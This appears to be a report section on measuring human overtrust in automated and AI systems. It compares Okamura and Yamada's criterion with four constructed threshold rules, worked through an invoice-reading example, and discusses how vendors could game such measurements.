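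In *Can We See It?*, Marsh explains that he and Mark Dibben later called trust that is positive but too low for cooperation "untrust". For example, his partner trusts him, but not enough to let him operate on her brain. Marsh also puts "trust, but verify" in this range, since someone who has to keep checking does not have enough trust for the job. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Powers (2025) similarly models trust as reduced monitoring, with agents checking a partner less once it has shown a certain level of cooperativeness.

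This threshold describes when people will rely on a machine, not whether they should. Its formula uses only the person's own judgments, so people with wildly inflated expectations and people with accurate ones can both be above it. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea this way for smart homes, where a "critical trust level" separates people who accept the automation from people who refuse it. Marsh and Dibben use the word "mistrust" for mistakes in either direction, whether trusting the unreliable or distrusting the reliable, but recognizing a mistake requires knowing how well the machine performs.

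### Okamura and Yamada's criterion

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compare a user's choices with actual performance. Their user decides whether to do each task by hand or leave it to a machine. At first they define overtrust as an estimate of the machine's success rate that is higher than the true rate. Because it is hard to measure people's estimates while they work, they replace this definition with two conditions that must both be true:

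*T* > *S* and *M* > *A*

*T* is the user's estimate of the machine's chance of success, and *A* is the machine's actual chance. *S* is the user's estimate of their own chance, and *M* is their actual chance. A user overtrusts the machine if they think it is better at the task than they are (*T* > *S*) when it is actually worse (*A* < *M*). Okamura and Yamada assume that users who choose the machine think it is better, which leaves only *M* and *A* to estimate.

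In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested the approach on 70 people who looked for potholes with a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants chose whether to inspect a picture of the road themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. In a preliminary test, people were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad, so the best strategy was to use the drone only in good weather. The screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

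The software detected overtrust when someone chose the drone in bad weather and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Some participants then saw the warning "This choice might not be a good idea." Among participants who began in good weather, those who never got warnings inspected 23% of the pictures themselves at first and 28% after the weather turned bad. With warnings, the share rose from 19% to 50%. The warnings helped, but people who got them still left half the bad-weather pictures to the drone, which was wrong half the time.

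The criterion is practical because nobody has to fill in a questionnaire, but it has drawbacks. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) points out that it detects overtrust only after a series of decisions, so it is hard to use for prevention. People may also choose the drone because it is less work, even if they know it is worse.

A user can meet both conditions without expecting too much of the machine. Suppose someone knows that the drone is right 50% of the time in bad weather, but thinks they would be right only 40% of the time, when they would actually be right 79% of the time. They choose the drone and count as overtrusting it, although their only mistake is underestimating their own ability. The conference paper's simpler criterion, *T* > *M* and *M* > *A*, avoids this problem because it implies *T* > *A*. But the software can't infer *T* > *M*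 from a choice, since people act on what they believe about their own ability.

### Four possible rules

The four rules below were constructed for this report to compare what different thresholds would imply. Each draws on existing work, but none is an established standard.

Suppose a program that reads invoices got 900 of 1,000 right in a test. Of its 400 users, 320 estimate that it is right 99% of the time and 80 estimate 89%, for an average of 97%. Checking an invoice takes two minutes and always finds and fixes any error.

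Under the gap rule, expectations are inflated if the average estimate exceeds the measured accuracy by more than a preset margin, after allowing for sampling error. The gap here is seven points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.1 to 8.9. The lower end of that interval is just above five points, so expectations count as inflated if the margin is five points. If the test had covered only 100 invoices, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 12.9, and nobody could be confident that the gap was larger than five points.

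The crossing rule is met when the expected and actual accuracy are on opposite sides of the break-even accuracy, above which checking the program's output takes more time than it saves. If an error wastes 40 minutes, the break-even accuracy is 95%. The estimate of 97% is above it and the actual 90% is below it, so users who act on the estimate will skip checks they should make. If an error wastes 10 minutes, the break-even accuracy is 80%. Both figures are above it, so users are right to skip the checks even though their estimate is too high.

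This is similar to Okamura and Yamada's criterion, but it compares unchecked use with checking, whereas theirs compares the machine with the person. By their criterion, the result would depend on how accurately users read invoices by hand. A user who is right 85% of the time would not overtrust the program, because the program is more accurate. But a user who knows they are right 93% of the time would overtrust the program if they left the work to it, believing it was right 97% of the time.

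Under the loss rule, the threshold is crossed when excess reliance causes more than a set amount of loss. If an error adds 40 minutes of work, skipping checks adds an average of 0.10 × 40 = 4 minutes per invoice. Checking takes two minutes, so the excess reliance loses two minutes per invoice. If an error adds only ten minutes, skipping checks adds an average of one minute, which is one minute less than checking takes.

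The prevalence rule is based on the share of users affected, so it needs another rule to define "affected." If it uses the crossing rule, 80% of users are affected when an error wastes 40 minutes, and none when it wastes ten. This share cannot be calculated from the average estimate alone. Because estimates cannot exceed 100%, an average of 97% means that at least 40% of users, and possibly all of them, gave an estimate above 95%.

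| Rule | Limit chosen for the example | 40-minute error | 10-minute error | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | More than 5 points | Inflated | Inflated | Lee and See's definition, with a margin added here |
| Crossing | Opposite sides of break-even | Inflated | Not inflated | Constructed here from the break-even formula |
| Loss | More than 1 minute per invoice | Inflated | Not inflated | Constructed here, although Guo and colleagues measure related losses |
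| Prevalence | More than 15% of users cross | Inflated | Not inflated | Constructed here, although courts have accepted similar shares in advertising cases |

The rules give different results for the ten-minute error, where users have a false belief that does them no harm. An employer deciding whom to train could reasonably ignore that belief, but a researcher studying what people believe should not, nor should anyone who expects the users' work to change. If the same people start to use the program for invoices on which an error wastes 40 minutes, the same belief will become harmful.

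The crossing rule can also count expectations as inflated when the resulting loss is very small. If users expect 95.1% accuracy and the program achieves 94.9%, they cross the 95% line, but skipping the checks loses them only about two seconds per invoice. The loss rule avoids this, but it is harder to apply because behavior does not always follow belief. Someone who knows the program is only 90% accurate and skips checks out of laziness loses the same two minutes as someone who believes it is 97% accurate, and if the employer makes everyone check every invoice, the loss is zero whatever people believe. To judge expectations, researchers would have to calculate what users would lose by acting on their estimates, or test whether users' behavior changes when they learn the true accuracy.

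### How a small overestimate can change behavior

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a small error in a worker's belief about an AI can change the worker's behavior as abruptly as a small difference in skill can. This is because each delegated task is worth the same to the worker, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A threshold set at a fixed margin can therefore miss a harmful error.

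In the earlier example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing a task by hand also takes effort worth one unit, working by hand is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 units. The table shows what this worker does under different beliefs about the AI, assuming they can't find any of its errors.

| Believed AI success rate | Expected value of delegating | Worker's choice | Actual success rate |
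|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (correct) | 3.10 | By hand | 75% |
| 67% | 3.38 | By hand | 75% |
| 68% | 3.52 | Delegate everything | 65% |
| 70% | 3.80 | Delegate everything | 65% |

In this example, an overestimate of two points has no effect, but an overestimate of three points makes the worker delegate everything and lowers the success rate by ten points. Raising the overestimate to five points causes no further loss. The worker loses 0.4 units per task. The employer loses more, because the worker's value by the employer's measure falls from 7.2 to 4.9, below the 6.4 needed to count as qualified. A gap rule with a margin of five points would not classify any of these beliefs as inflated.

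Huang and colleagues also compare workers of different abilities. When workers believe that the AI succeeds 70% of the time instead of 65%, more of them delegate when they shouldn't. When they underestimate the AI, more of them work by hand, which prevents some harm but loses some of the benefits.

The switch can be more gradual. In one extension of the model, relying on the AI carries an extra penalty that rises with the square of the share of tasks delegated. If the penalty for delegating everything is 0.1 units, the worker above would delegate 10% of tasks at a believed success rate of 68%, 80% of them at 69%, and all of them from about 69.3%. When tasks vary in difficulty, workers may also delegate some kinds and not others, which blurs the boundaries further. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, and real workers probably don't know their own success rates well enough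 to act so precisely. In the model, though, the size of an overestimate can be a poor guide to its effect.

### Rare but serious errors

A fixed margin becomes useless as systems improve. Users of a system that is 99.9% accurate can overestimate its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so they could never exceed a five-point margin, even if the system's remaining errors were disastrous.

Suppose the invoice program sends money to the wrong account once in every 1,000 invoices, and each such error takes 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) to fix. Users think this happens once in 100,000 invoices, so they overestimate the program's reliability by only about 0.1 percentage points. But if they skip checks, they will spend an average of ten minutes per invoice fixing these errors alone, compared with two minutes for a check. Their expectations are inflated under the crossing rule, because the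 break-even rate for such an error, one in 5,000, lies between the rate they believe and the actual rate. They are also inflated under a loss rule with a limit of one minute. The gap rule works better here if it uses the ratio of the error rates, since these users underestimate the rate of serious errors by a factor of 100.

All the rules need data on serious errors, which are hard to get because such errors are rare. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing no serious errors. If every error in the test wasted only ten minutes, researchers would wrongly conclude that users should skip checks. They would need to test about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment.

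A loss rule based on averages also works poorly for errors that can kill, because it would allow more fatal errors if the system saved enough time on everything else. A regulator might instead set a maximum acceptable rate for fatal errors and ask whether users believe the system meets it when it does not.

### Averages that hide differences

The program's overall accuracy is 90%, but it could also be much more accurate on some kinds of invoices than on others. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 invoices in the test were typed and 300 were handwritten, and users expect 97% accuracy on both.

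| | Typed | Handwritten | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 693 of 700 | 207 of 300 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 69% | 90% |
| Gap from an estimate of 97% | 2 points too low | 28 points too high | 7 points too high |
| Crosses 80% (10-minute error) | No | Yes | No |
| Crosses 95% (40-minute error) | No | Yes | Yes |

With a ten-minute error, skipping the check on a handwritten invoice loses 3.1 minutes on average, while checking takes two, so the overestimate does harm there even though it seemed harmless across all invoices. With a 40-minute error, the best policy is to check only the handwritten invoices, for an average loss of 0.88 minutes per invoice overall. Users who check nothing therefore lose about 3.1 minutes more per invoice than they would under the best policy, rather than the two minutes calculated earlier.

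Averages can also hide differences between users. If the program is right 90% of the time, but half of users think it is right 100% of the time and half think 80%, the average gap is zero. Yet the users who expect 100% would skip checks they should make when an error wastes 40 minutes. The prevalence rule would reveal this, but it can miss a smaller group. If new employees make up 10% of users and all of them expect too much, the share of all users who expect too much can still be under a 15% limit. That share also doesn't show how much each affected user loses.

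Researchers can avoid these problems by applying a rule separately to each important kind of task and group of users. But they should choose the groups in advance. If they test 20 groups in which nothing is wrong, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about one false alarm.

### How a vendor could get around the rules

A company whose product has to meet a threshold could do so by changing the measurement instead of the product. Under the gap rule, it could choose easy test cases to raise the measured accuracy. It could also remind people of the program's faults just before asking for their estimates, which might lower the estimates without changing how people use the program.

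A small test would also help the company if the rule requires others to show that the gap exceeds the margin. With 100 invoices, as noted above, they could not show this even if the gap were seven points. The rule could instead require the company to show that the gap is smaller than the margin. If the true gap were two points, a test of 1,000 invoices would usually show that it was under the five-point margin, but a test of 100 usually would not. The company would then have a reason to run the larger test.

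The crossing and loss rules depend on how much harm an error does, which is easy to understate. If a company counts the 10 minutes its customer spends correcting an invoice but not the 30 minutes the supplier spends, it will put the break-even accuracy at 80% instead of 95%. The company could also eliminate the loss from excess reliance by forcing users to check everything. If an error really wastes only 10 minutes, this makes users lose a minute per invoice, so a fair loss rule would also count unnecessary checks.

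Under the prevalence rule, the company could choose whom to survey. In the earlier example of car owners, 42% of regular users treated their car as self-driving, but only about 16% of all owners did, because most owners rarely used the system. With a limit of 20%, the company would fail if it surveyed regular users and pass if it surveyed all owners. A small percentage can also be a large number of people, since 10% of ten million users is a million.

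An outside body could prevent much of this by deciding in advance how heavily to weigh each kind of error, which survey questions to ask and whom to survey, and by keeping the test cases secret. It would also have to repeat the test when the company changes the product.
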